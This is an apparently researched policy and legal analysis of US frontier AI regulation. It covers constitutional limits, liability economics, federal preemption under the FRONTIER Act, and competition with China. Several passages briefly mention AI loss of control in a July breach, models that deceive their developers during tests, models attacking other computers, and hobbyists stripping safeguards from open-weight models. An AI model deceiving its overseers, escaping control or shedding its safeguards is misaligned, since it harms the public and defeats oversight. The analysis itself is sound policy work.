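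Brasher's answer to the insurance case is the weakest part of the opinion. The exemption for inactive businesses covers only companies that already existed on 1 January 2020, so a company formed later and never used would still have to report. West Virginia and its allies objected more broadly that the Supreme Court had always looked at what the regulated person was doing, such as growing wheat or running a motel, whereas Brasher looked at what kind of thing a company is. On his reasoning, they argued, Congress could regulate people for holding a marriage or driving licence.

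A frontier AI law would probably survive even if the challengers are right. They accept that Congress may regulate particular activities of companies, such as issuing securities in interstate commerce, and training a model for sale is an activity of that kind. A duty that begins when a developer starts a training run above 10^26 operations regulates conduct, and size tiers like those in the House bill only sort companies that are already training. A law that required every software company above a certain revenue to register, in case it one day trained a frontier model, would be easier to challenge and might survive only under Brasher's reasoning.

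On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear either case, as Pinner (2026) reported. This leaves the Eleventh Circuit's decision standing but is not a ruling that it was correct. The Court turns down most petitions without giving reasons, and the government had suggested two reasons to do so that did not depend on whether the Act was constitutional. According to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*, the government argued that the case might be moot because the Treasury had by then exempted American companies, and that no appeals court had yet considered the Act in its narrower form. Other appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, remain free to disagree with the Eleventh.

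### What the government can make a company disclose

Most frontier AI laws work by requiring developers to disclose information, and the First Amendment restricts compelled speech even when the commerce power allows Congress to regulate. The Eleventh Circuit did not decide how the First Amendment applies to ownership reports, because the plaintiffs mentioned it but made no argument based on it.

Disclosure rules are most vulnerable when they expose whom people associate with. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. The Libertarian Party of Mississippi, one of the Texas challengers to the Corporate Transparency Act, raises a similar concern. Nobody owns the party, so its lawyers say the "beneficial owners" it would have to report include leading members and donors. Reports on how an AI model behaved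 in a test don't raise this concern, because they don't reveal anyone's political associations.

Courts give governments more room to require disclosure of facts about a product. In a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service, as long as the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. Appeals courts have since accepted purposes other than preventing deception.

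Judges are more sceptical of laws that require a company to give an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled for X, formerly Twitter, against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The same year it upheld an order blocking a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content.

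The table suggests how these principles might apply to frontier developers. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these duties.

| Duty | What the developer has to state | First Amendment risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidential incident report** | What happened and when | Low |
| **Published test results** | How the model performed | Fairly low |
| **Published risk assessment** | How dangerous the developer thinks the model is | Uncertain |
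| **Warning in the government's words** | A view the developer may reject | High if experts dispute the warning |

A developer could correctly argue that the chance of its model causing mass deaths is scientifically disputed. The three state laws reduce this problem by letting each developer write its own framework. They also concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not the kinds of lawful speech at issue in the Ninth Circuit cases. That court will have another chance to consider AI companies' speech rights when it hears xAI's appeal over California's training-data law.

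Inspections raise a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the ownership reports partly because every covered company had to provide the same limited facts and no official chose whom to question. It relied on a 1974 decision that let the government make banks report large cash transactions. That reasoning fits a standard incident form for all developers well, but not an evaluator's continuing access to a developer's files. For that kind of access, the law might have to let the developer challenge a demand before complying, as the Supreme Court required in 2015 for hotels whose guest registers the police wanted to see.

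Companies have speech and privacy rights of their own, so the fact that the standards regulate firms and not individuals helps the case for compulsion less against objections based on those rights than it does under the commerce power. It helps most with rules that require standard factual reports and least with rules that force companies to state opinions or allow open-ended inspections.

### A few firms that deal with each other repeatedly

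If the Corporate Transparency Act applied in full, a regulator with 1,000 staff would have one person for every 32,600 companies, whereas a regulator with 100 staff could assign ten people to each developer under a frontier law that covered ten of them. Frontier developers are also easy to find, because their training runs need large data centres and a lot of electricity. Their internal use of models is harder to observe, as the July breach showed, but a compulsory rule would still be far cheaper to enforce against them than against the general public.

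The same facts make voluntary agreement easier, which weakens the claim that only compulsion can work. Olson expected small groups to cooperate more readily, and repeated contact gives their members a way to punish cheating. In the two-developer game described earlier, each firm gets 5 if both are careful, 3 if both go fast, and 7 if it alone goes fast. Suppose that the game repeats every year, and that both firms are careful until one cheats, after which both go fast for good. A cheat gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Cheating does not pay if

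2 ≤ 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ / (1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 0.5. If a firm could cheat for two years before its rival noticed, δ would have to be at least 0.71.

A company that values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's would keep a voluntary safety agreement. But if it sees an even chance that some developer will win the race for good within the year, it has only half the chance of benefiting from further cooperation. The 90 per cent falls to 45 per cent and the agreement collapses, even if cheating would be noticed at once. Voluntary restraint is therefore least reliable when developers believe the race is nearly over, which is also when the models are likely to be most dangerous.

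Companies are better than individuals at avoiding rules. A developer can move a training run to another state more easily than an engineer can move a family. A federal law would make moving between states pointless, but developers could still move abroad. They can also lobby to weaken a law before it passes and keep lobbying afterwards.

The Corporate Transparency Act shows how far an agency can narrow a law after it passes. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies by regulation. *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act* (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, 2025) reports that this cut the Act's reach from tens of millions of businesses to a few thousand foreign ones. The exemption became final in August 2026. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October, complaining that the Treasury had exempted 99.9 per cent of the entities the Act covered,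 according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). Small-business groups had fought the Act for years, but it is hard to tell how much their lobbying achieved, because the administration had also changed and the Treasury said that reports from domestic companies would not be very useful to investigators.

Frontier developers have far more money than those groups, and fewer of them need to agree on what to ask for. Congress could make their lobbying harder by writing the main duties into the statute. By contrast, the Corporate Transparency Act's reporting duty took effect only through Treasury regulations, and the Act lets the Treasury add exemptions. However, a more specific statute would be harder to update as AI changes.

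A state law that relies on a federal definition can narrow when that definition does. New York had passed its own ownership law for limited liability companies, using the federal definition of a company that must report. When the Treasury narrowed that definition, New York's law narrowed too. On 19 December 2025, Governor Hochul vetoed a bill to separate the state law from the federal one. Hardy and colleagues report that she objected to imposing a duty on New York businesses that federal law did not. In the same month she signed the RAISE Act, which imposed duties on frontier developers that federal law did not.

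The three state frontier laws are better protected because state officials must approve any federal standard that replaces the laws' reporting duties. But those officials would need to keep checking approved standards, since a federal agency could later relax them.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability alone does not give developers enough reason to prevent a catastrophe, because they could not pay the full damages, as the insurance example showed. If victims could always recover their full losses, a developer would have a financial reason to take every worthwhile precaution, whichever state the victims lived in, and compulsory standards would add little.

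Suppose a developer worth $50 billion faces a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to the world is $10 billion. The developer can lose at most $50 billion, so the expected loss to its owners is $0.5 billion, or 5 per cent of the true figure. More generally, if W is the company's worth, H the harm and p the probability, the company counts

p × the smaller of W and H

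while society counts pH.

Suppose a precaution costing $1 billion would halve the chance of the catastrophe to 0.5 per cent, reducing the expected harm to society by $5 billion. The table shows what developers of different sizes would do if they considered only their own losses.

| Developer's worth | Expected loss it counts without the precaution | What the precaution saves it | Does it pay $1 billion for the precaution? |
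|---|---|---|---|
| **$50 billion** | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | No |
| **$200 billion** | $2 billion | $1 billion | Indifferent |
| **$500 billion** | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |

Even the $500 billion developer would reject the precaution if it cost $3 billion, although society would still gain $2 billion from it. A large parent company might also take fewer precautions than its size suggests if it put its AI work into a subsidiary, because the courts might limit victims to the subsidiary's assets. The state frontier laws guard against a related tactic by counting affiliates' revenue in the test for whether a developer is large.

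These figures support compulsion for catastrophes much more than for ordinary accidents. A company worth $50 billion takes into account the full cost of a $2 billion accident if the victims can prove what happened and sue. Liability could deal with many cases like the Hugging Face intrusion without new safety rules. It works less well if victims can't trace the damage to a particular model, and not at all if a catastrophe destroys the courts.

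Raising the damages would not help, because the developer in the example would already lose everything it has. A fine for skipping a precaution works better because the government can collect it while the company still has money. If the government detects half of all violations, a $1 billion fine for skipping a required test costs a violator $0.5 billion on average, which gives the $50 billion developer as much reason to run the test as its expected liability for the catastrophe does. The state laws' maximum fines are far too small to do this.

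Individuals are even less able to pay than companies. Someone with $100,000 who faced the same 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm would expect to lose only $1,000, though the expected harm is $10 billion. The law has long used prison to deter people who can't pay. Companies can't go to prison, and limited liability usually protects their owners, so in this respect the case for rules that apply before any harm is done is stronger for companies. Congress could threaten executives with prison, as the Corporate Transparency Act does for people who wilfully fail to report. That would restore some of the deterrent, but it would also bring back the moral objections to compelling a person.

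### Academics, modifiers and employees

A university that trains a powerful model creates the same spillover as a company that does, but the case for regulating it under the commerce power is less straightforward if it never sells anything. Congress could probably still do so, since its power has extended even to wheat grown for a farm's own use, and a large training run involves buying a great deal of computing. Cost is a more practical problem, because a $20 million safety programme is a minor expense for a leading developer but more than a laboratory with a $5 million grant could pay. For now, the 10^26 threshold exempts almost every university because few could afford a run that large.

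Academics also have a stronger free speech claim than firms do. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech, siding with a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online despite export rules. It is less clear that trained model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, would be protected, because no human can read an argument in them. Still, a rule that stopped a professor from publishing would face a much stronger First Amendment objection than one requiring a company to report an incident.

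People who modify open-weight models are further removed from the companies that legislators had in mind when they wrote the frontier laws. Because the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download such a model, run it and train it further. Removing a model's safeguards this way takes far less computing than building it. State laws count later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold, so someone who modified a model that already exceeded it might arguably become a frontier developer. But only large developers face fines under these laws, so a hobbyist who removed the safeguards would have little to fear from them.

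Congress could reach that hobbyist more easily than the 2012 insurance decision suggests. Modifying a model is an activity, and the person probably downloaded it over the internet, a channel of interstate commerce. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress may forbid harmful uses of those channels even when the harmful act is outside commerce. After the Supreme Court struck down the ban on guns near schools, Congress rewrote it to cover guns that had moved in or otherwise affected interstate commerce, and lower courts have generally upheld the new version. Congress could similarly ban removing safeguards from models that had crossed state lines. That ban would be much harder to enforce, because the government would have to find out what people do on their own computers.

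Employees bear some of the burden of rules on their company. If Congress required background checks for everyone with access to a dangerous model's weights, an engineer who failed one could lose a career, just as someone could under a rule on individuals. The requirement might still be justified, since a single employee could leak the weights, but the argument that companies have no livelihoods to lose would not apply. Other rules relieve employees of a burden, as the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois do by letting an engineer report a danger without having to give up a job.

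### When training becomes cheap

All four differences depend on dangerous models being too expensive for individuals to make, and that may not last. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million and takes 10^26 operations, and that the cost halves every year. The table shows how the cost would fall and how much computing the model would need if the whole saving came from better training methods.

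| Year | Cost of training | Who could afford it | Computing needed if better methods explain the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | $100 million | Large companies | 10^26 operations |
| **3** | $12.5 million | Well-funded start-ups, a few universities | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| **7** | $780,000 | Small companies, wealthy individuals | 7.8 × 10^23 |
| **10** | $98,000 | Many individuals | 9.8 × 10^22 |

When the cost of training a model falls, the effect on the law depends on the cause. If chips become cheaper, the model still takes 10^26 operations, so a law with that threshold still covers it but begins to apply to small companies and eventually to individuals. If training methods improve, the model needs less computing and falls below the threshold, so the law no longer covers it even though it is just as dangerous. Both are likely to happen at once. Open-weight releases can bring a model to small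 companies and individuals within a day, because whoever downloads it pays nothing for its training.

The danger also grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each actor independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of using such a model to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 0.1 per cent with ten companies and 63 per cent with 10,000 people. A law that cut each person's chance by nine-tenths would still leave a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one disaster among the 10,000. Real people are not equally dangerous, and defences improve, but with that many people even a law that almost everyone obeys can fail.

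By then, most of the reasons for compelling frontier developers would no longer apply. The rules would burden individuals directly, and there would be too many of them for the government to watch or for them to police one another. They would also have almost no money to pay for the harm. The spillover would still be as large as ever, so a government would have to either accept the risk or monitor private computers closely enough to raise the most serious Fourth Amendment objections.

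One way to put off that choice is to regulate the companies that individuals depend on. A bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, which lets the government look for money laundering without questioning every customer. Congress could similarly require cloud companies to report customers who rent enough computing to train a dangerous model, and companies that make custom DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. These firms are easier to find and inspect than their customers. Reports from cloud companies would stop being useful once people could train or modify dangerous models on machines at home, but a would-be bioterrorist would probably still need materials or equipment from someone else.

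Rules on frontier developers would be useful even if they only delayed the spread of a dangerous ability, provided that others used the delay. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos gave software makers about four months to repair flaws. A delay is less useful against a threat that defenders don't know how to stop.

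## Should a federal law set a minimum, a maximum or both?

Congress has the power to regulate companies that train frontier models, so it has to decide how much to leave to the states. It could set a minimum, a maximum or a single standard that serves as both. People who agree that spillovers justify a federal law still disagree about this, because states can regulate too little or too much.

### What each spillover calls for

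A federal minimum corrects the weak rules that states with many developers tend to choose, and a federal maximum corrects the overly strict rules that states with few developers can pass.

Suppose a law can make developers spend some months on safety tests before they train a more powerful model. Each month costs the country $50 million (an invented figure) and brings a smaller benefit than the month before.

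| Months required | Benefit of the last month | Total benefit | Total cost | Net gain to the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| **2** | 80 | 180 | 100 | 80 |
| **3** | 60 | 240 | 150 | 90 |
| **4** | 40 | 280 | 200 | 80 |
| **5** | 30 | 310 | 250 | 60 |
| **6** | 20 | 330 | 300 | 30 |

The country does best with three months of testing. A state that gets 12 per cent of the benefit and bears half the cost would pay $25 million for the first month and get back $12 million, so it requires no testing. A state that gets the same share of the benefit but bears 5 per cent of the cost pays $2.5 million a month. It requires five months, because a sixth would bring in only $2.4 million.

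Because developers train one model for the whole country, the five-month rule applies everywhere unless Congress blocks it. The next table compares a federal standard that states can't change with a federal minimum that states can exceed.

| Months Congress requires | Net gain if states may add nothing | Net gain if one state still requires five |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 60 |
| **1** | 50 | 60 |
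| **2** | 80 | 60 |
| **3** | 90 | 60 |

A single federal standard is better than a minimum that states can exceed if Congress can be trusted to get within a month of the right answer. The minimum is better if Congress might settle for one month or none. If Congress is equally likely to choose three months or none, the single standard gains $45 million on average and the minimum gains $60 million. Congress could also set both a minimum of two months and a maximum of four, which would guarantee a gain of at least $80 million.

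Nobody knows the real benefits of testing. If each month were worth twice as much, the strict state's five months would be the right number. If each were worth half as much, even the first month would only break even. This uncertainty is a reason to let states try different rules on reporting and audits, because the country can compare the results, but not on training, because the strictest rule applies everywhere.

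This points to a federal law that sets both a minimum and a maximum for rules on training, but only a minimum for reporting and audits.

### Congress can regulate developers but can't give orders to legislatures

Under the Constitution's anticommandeering doctrine, Congress may set a minimum or a maximum by regulating private persons, but it may not order states to pass or enforce laws.

The doctrine took its modern form in *New York v. United States* (1992), a case about a collective-action problem. Only three states had disposal sites for low-level radioactive waste, and the others sent their waste there. In 1985 Congress passed a law, based on a compromise that state governors had negotiated, to make each state arrange for its own waste. A state that missed the last deadline had to take ownership of the waste and pay for any damage. The Supreme Court struck down that penalty because it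 made states choose between legislating as Congress wished and accepting a liability that Congress had no power to impose. It upheld the milder incentives, which let states with disposal sites charge more to states that fell behind and eventually refuse their waste.

*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the doctrine to laws that forbid states to legislate. A 1992 federal law barred most states from authorising sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to allow. The Court saw no difference between ordering a legislature to pass a law and ordering it not to. Preemption is still lawful if it rests on one of Congress's listed powers and its real effect is to regulate private actors.

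The clause's wording doesn't settle the matter. Congress deregulated air fares in 1978 and forbade states to enforce laws on fares and routes. The Court in *Murphy* treated that ban as giving airlines a right to set their own fares, though it looks like an order to states.

| What Congress writes | Likely result in court |
|---|---|
| Every state must pass an incident-reporting law | Invalid, because it orders legislatures to act |
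| No state may pass an AI safety law, with no federal rule or right for developers | Invalid, because it regulates only states |
| Developers must report within 72 hours, and states may not add to this duty | Valid ceiling |
| Developers must report within 72 hours, and states may require more | Valid floor |
| State officials must enforce the federal duty | Invalid |
| State officials may enforce it if they wish | Valid |
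| A state may run its own programme if it meets a federal minimum, and otherwise a federal agency regulates developers there | Valid, as with strip mining |

As the airline example shows, Congress could validly achieve almost the same effect as the invalid ban in the second row by giving every developer a right to train models free of state safety duties. The original 2025 moratorium came close to the invalid ban.

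### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two committees that day and no action since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January unless both houses pass it first.

The bill covers any organisation operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its duties grow with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years and including affiliates.

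| Tier | Size test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | None beyond the computing threshold | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| **Large** | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register, and summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
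| **Very large** | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The spending test covers some companies that the state laws treat as small. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $60 million would count as large under the bill, but not under the states' test of $500 million in annual revenue. A secretive laboratory that had spent $2 billion and sold nothing would not count as large, although its model could do just as much damage.

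Unlike the state laws, the bill would set minimum requirements for frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write these requirements within 180 days and review them every year.

An auditor would check whether a developer had followed its framework, while a verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, would judge whether the framework and the precautions were good enough. The verifier would have access to staff and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. If it later decided that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have to say so within seven days. This addresses Wisor's complaint that a developer could pass its audit and still release something dangerous, but only for the largest companies.

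Verifiers would judge precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which is a weaker standard than it sounds. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $40 billion and expected losses from catastrophe of $30 billion, and a $1 billion precaution would halve those losses. The model would pass without the precaution, even though taking it would make society $14 billion better off. A better test would require the developer to take every precaution worth more than it cost.

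The bill also sets no penalty for rejecting a verifier's advice. A developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then gives an opinion on it. The Under Secretary could write rules that make some corrections compulsory. Without such rules, the government can stop a model only if the danger is imminent.

Developers would choose and pay their verifiers. Karpf worried about the same arrangement between Anthropic and its evaluators. The bill's safeguard is that the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its recommendations. This safeguard matters more because the bill shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, letting victims sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

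The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the July breach. It counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt, and its exception for tests applies only to models that deceive their developers. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could dispute the term's meaning. The reports would also go to any state attorney general who signed up for them, so officials in Ohio, for example, could learn of a danger that California might keep confidential under its own law.

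Fines can reach $1 million per violation, as in the state laws, but each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that went a year without the required framework could owe $365 million, far less than the $2 billion that going fast was worth in the two-developer game.

### How the emergency orders would work

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophe much as the state laws do, and the Hugging Face intrusion alone would probably not have met its thresholds.

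1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer gets a chance to fix the problem first unless there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days, and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
4. Before it lapses, the Secretary may replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and may renew that order only by making a new finding on the current facts.

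Orders could restrict a model for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. For up to 45 of those days, courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. For a company that thinks it is about to win the AI race, the threat of prison for its executives may matter more than the fine.

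Other parts of the section protect developers from misuse of this power. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and send every order to Congress within three days. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI, which studies AI law, had complained that the government improvised a heavy-handed response against one company with "no due process". The bill would set a procedure, but an official could still avoid it by citing another ground, such as export control.

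### Which state laws the July bill would block

The bill's preemption clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for children, and rules for their own purchasing.

State rules in those three areas do the least harm to outsiders, because developers can comply without changing the model. But the clause does not expressly block state laws that require a shutdown capability, compel months of testing or ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, though a court might find that such laws conflict with the federal scheme. Congress would be capping paperwork requirements while leaving the costliest rules to the states, which is the reverse of what it should do if the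 aim is to limit the costs that states impose on outsiders.

The clause also protects developers that the bill does not regulate. It covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. If a company trained a dangerous model with a tenth of that computing power, no state could make it report an incident involving catastrophic risk. A challenge under *Murphy* would be strongest here, because the bill imposes no federal duty on such a company. The bill's defenders would have to argue that Congress was giving small developers a right to be free of these state rules, as it did with airlines.

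That gap would widen as better training methods let developers build dangerous models below the threshold. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could bring such models back under the law.

The word "new" could also cause trouble, because it might mean any duty beyond the federal ones or only duties that a state adds after the bill becomes law. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets, which suggests the broader meaning. A state defending its law would argue that, in the ordinary sense of the word, a duty in force since January 2026 isn't new.

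If the broader meaning applied, developers would face very few binding rules for a time. The preemption clause has no start date of its own, so it would take effect at once. The federal framework and audit duties would begin a year later, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. Congress could close the gap by adding a sentence that kept each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

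The sponsors' 269-page June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The July bill blocks fewer kinds of state law but never expires. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, objected to the three-year clause because "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported. His objection applies even more strongly to permanent preemption.

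*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group ARI, criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public, including employees, could confidentially report a critical incident, but the bill wouldn't protect employees from being fired for doing so. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, and those provisions would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas.

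### Trahan's November version

In July, Trahan praised the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on", in Rep. Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). On 19 November she published a summary of a revised version that drops this aim. The revised version would keep state laws that are more protective than the bill and displace weaker ones, "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

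Trahan promised in her announcement to release the full text later, but Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that she had not done so. The clause's effect will depend on its exact wording, and the summary is the only guide to it. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

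Somebody would have to decide which state laws are "more protective", a problem Broadband Breakfast also raises. Illinois protects whistleblowers, which the July bill does not, but Illinois's fines are much smaller. A court comparing whole laws would have to weigh the whistleblower protection against the smaller fines, while a court comparing clause by clause would keep the protection and drop the fines. Under the clause-by-clause test, the federal 72-hour reporting deadline would replace California's 15-day deadline and match New York's. Under the Clean Air Act, regulators compare whole sets of rules when California seeks permission for its own car standards, but a clause-by-clause test would suit frontier AI better because most of the duties in these laws work independently.

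Congress could also give the decision to the Under Secretary, which would be quicker than years of lawsuits. But an administration hostile to state AI laws could then declare them weaker, so states would want courts to be able to overrule the decision.

Industry fears that a federal minimum would leave the present patchwork of state laws in place. At the December panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said the real question was whether the country has "a harmonized national approach". Alan Butler of EPIC answered that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Butler's approach would produce much of the uniformity that Schruers wants, because states would have less reason to go further than a strict federal law.

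A floor would also burden developers less than the debate suggests. State laws already accept an approved federal standard for incident reports, so many duplicate reports would disappear even without a ceiling. A floor would still allow strict state rules on training, which alarm developers most, but the July bill did not expressly rule those out either. If Trahan wanted to offer Obernolte something in return for the floor, a ceiling limited to training rules would protect developers more than the clause she has dropped. That trade would be bad for safety unless the bill also set a federal minimum for testing before training, which the July version lacks.

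Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a testing and disclosure bill that would set its own minimum. He said in November that he would reject a federal maximum.

### Rival designs

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act addresses a different danger, harm already under way, through shutdown orders. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A newly released model would have no such earnings, so the law might not cover it in the months when its dangers were least understood.

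In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, it would not require evaluators to be licensed, and the government could block a model only after persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets the Secretary act first. Anthropic's approach protects better against political abuse but could be too slow for a model that was already attacking other computers. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording after safety advocates objected.

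Amodei's November essay went further than the leaked bill. He set out five principles for a federal law:

- compulsory risk assessments
- testing by outsiders
- evaluators working inside the laboratories
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

The wait is the only one of these that directly slows every developer at once, so a careful American company would not lose ground to a careless American rival. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. The effect might be modest, though, since most of the risk remained in Gan's model even with a year's delay.

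Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. AP quotes Sanders calling it "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say people cannot control. A ban would remove American developers' incentive to race toward superintelligence, which no audit can do. But it would not address cyberattacks by less capable models, such as the July 2026 attacks, and regulators would need to detect that a model was approaching superintelligence before its training finished. A ban would also forgo any benefits superintelligence could bring, so its supporters have to believe that the risk outweighs them.

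President Trump's June 2026 executive order created voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, as Roll Call reported. A review could find a cyber danger that the developer had missed, and other companies would benefit if the agencies shared their methods. But a developer in a hurry can decline a review, and the developers that would decline pose the greatest danger to the public.

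| Proposal | Harm that crosses borders | Pressure from rivals | Costs exported by strict states |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act, July** | Covered above 10^26 operations | Same reporting duties for rivals of similar size, but no limit on speed | Blocks disclosure, audit and reporting duties, but not expressly training rules |
| **Trahan's November version** | Covered, and stricter states can add protection | Adds audits of AI that builds AI | Mostly left alone |
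| **Amodei's principles** | Covered by testing and power to block training | Partly covered by the compulsory wait | Depends on how the law treats states |
| **Ban on superintelligence** | Covered for the most powerful systems only | Covered within the United States for those systems | Leaves state rules on other models alone |
| **Voluntary federal reviews** | Covered only when developers take part | Not covered | Not covered |

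None of the five combines a federal minimum for testing before training with a ceiling on state training rules and freedom for states to require more disclosure. Congress could build that combination from the FRONTIER Act by adding the testing duty, keeping Trahan's minimum for reports and audits, and applying the ceiling to training rules instead. Until Congress is confident in its testing minimum, it could set the ceiling to expire after a few years, as the sponsors planned for state laws in June.

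## Does federal action help if other countries do not follow?

A federal law could stop American states from passing risks and costs on to one another, but countries also pass them on to each other. The United States hosts most of the strongest developers, so it would bear most of the cost of strict rules, while people everywhere would share the protection. Its position in the world is roughly like California's within the country, except that no higher government can impose rules on it.

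Under Cooter and Siegel's smallest-unit principle, a world government should regulate a model that could help start a pandemic. The case for federal action can therefore seem to support a world government, which nobody can create, rather than regulation by Congress, which represents only a fraction of the people at risk.

The inequality that shows when a state decides badly also applies to a country. Suppose a rule protects everyone on Earth equally and, to use invented cost shares, Californians would bear 40 per cent of its worldwide cost and Americans as a whole 60 per cent. California has about 0.5 per cent of the world's people, so a legislature that considered only Californians would want worldwide benefits more than 80 times the costs. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a Congress that considered only Americans would want benefits more than 15 times the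 costs. Congress comes closer to the right decision as long as California would bear more than an eighth of the national cost, but it would still turn down many good rules.

### What an American law can do alone

American rules directly reduce the danger from how American companies run their own models, and people in other countries benefit without doing anything. A containment rule for American laboratories could have protected Hugging Face in July, regardless of what Chinese developers did.

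Rules against misuse become less effective as foreign models catch up. If American developers must stop their models from helping with pathogens, an attacker can wait for a foreign model that does help, especially one with open weights. In June, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, put the American lead over China at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). On that estimate, a rule would delay attackers' access to each dangerous ability by six to nine months, longer than the four-month delay Anthropic achieved by holding back Mythos.

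A federal law would stop American companies from undercutting one another, but it would do nothing about pressure from abroad. In Gan's race model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. A country that restrains all its laboratories should achieve more than one laboratory acting alone, particularly while those laboratories are one another's closest rivals.

### The China objection

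The Trump administration opposes national limits mainly because of China. In September, after company leaders called for a slower pace, Trump wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*. Later that month he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him estimating the American lead at a year or more.

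The size of the lead limits how long American developers could wait. If each of the pauses that Amodei proposes lasted 90 days and Chinese developers never paused, two or three would use up the lead that Sacks described, and four to six would use up a lead of 12 to 18 months. One pause would not use up the lead on either estimate, but a law that required one before every big advance might.

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down a little too. American officials and companies accuse some of them of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and they would have less to copy. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have narrowed the gap despite American chip controls, so their progress doesn't depend on copying alone.

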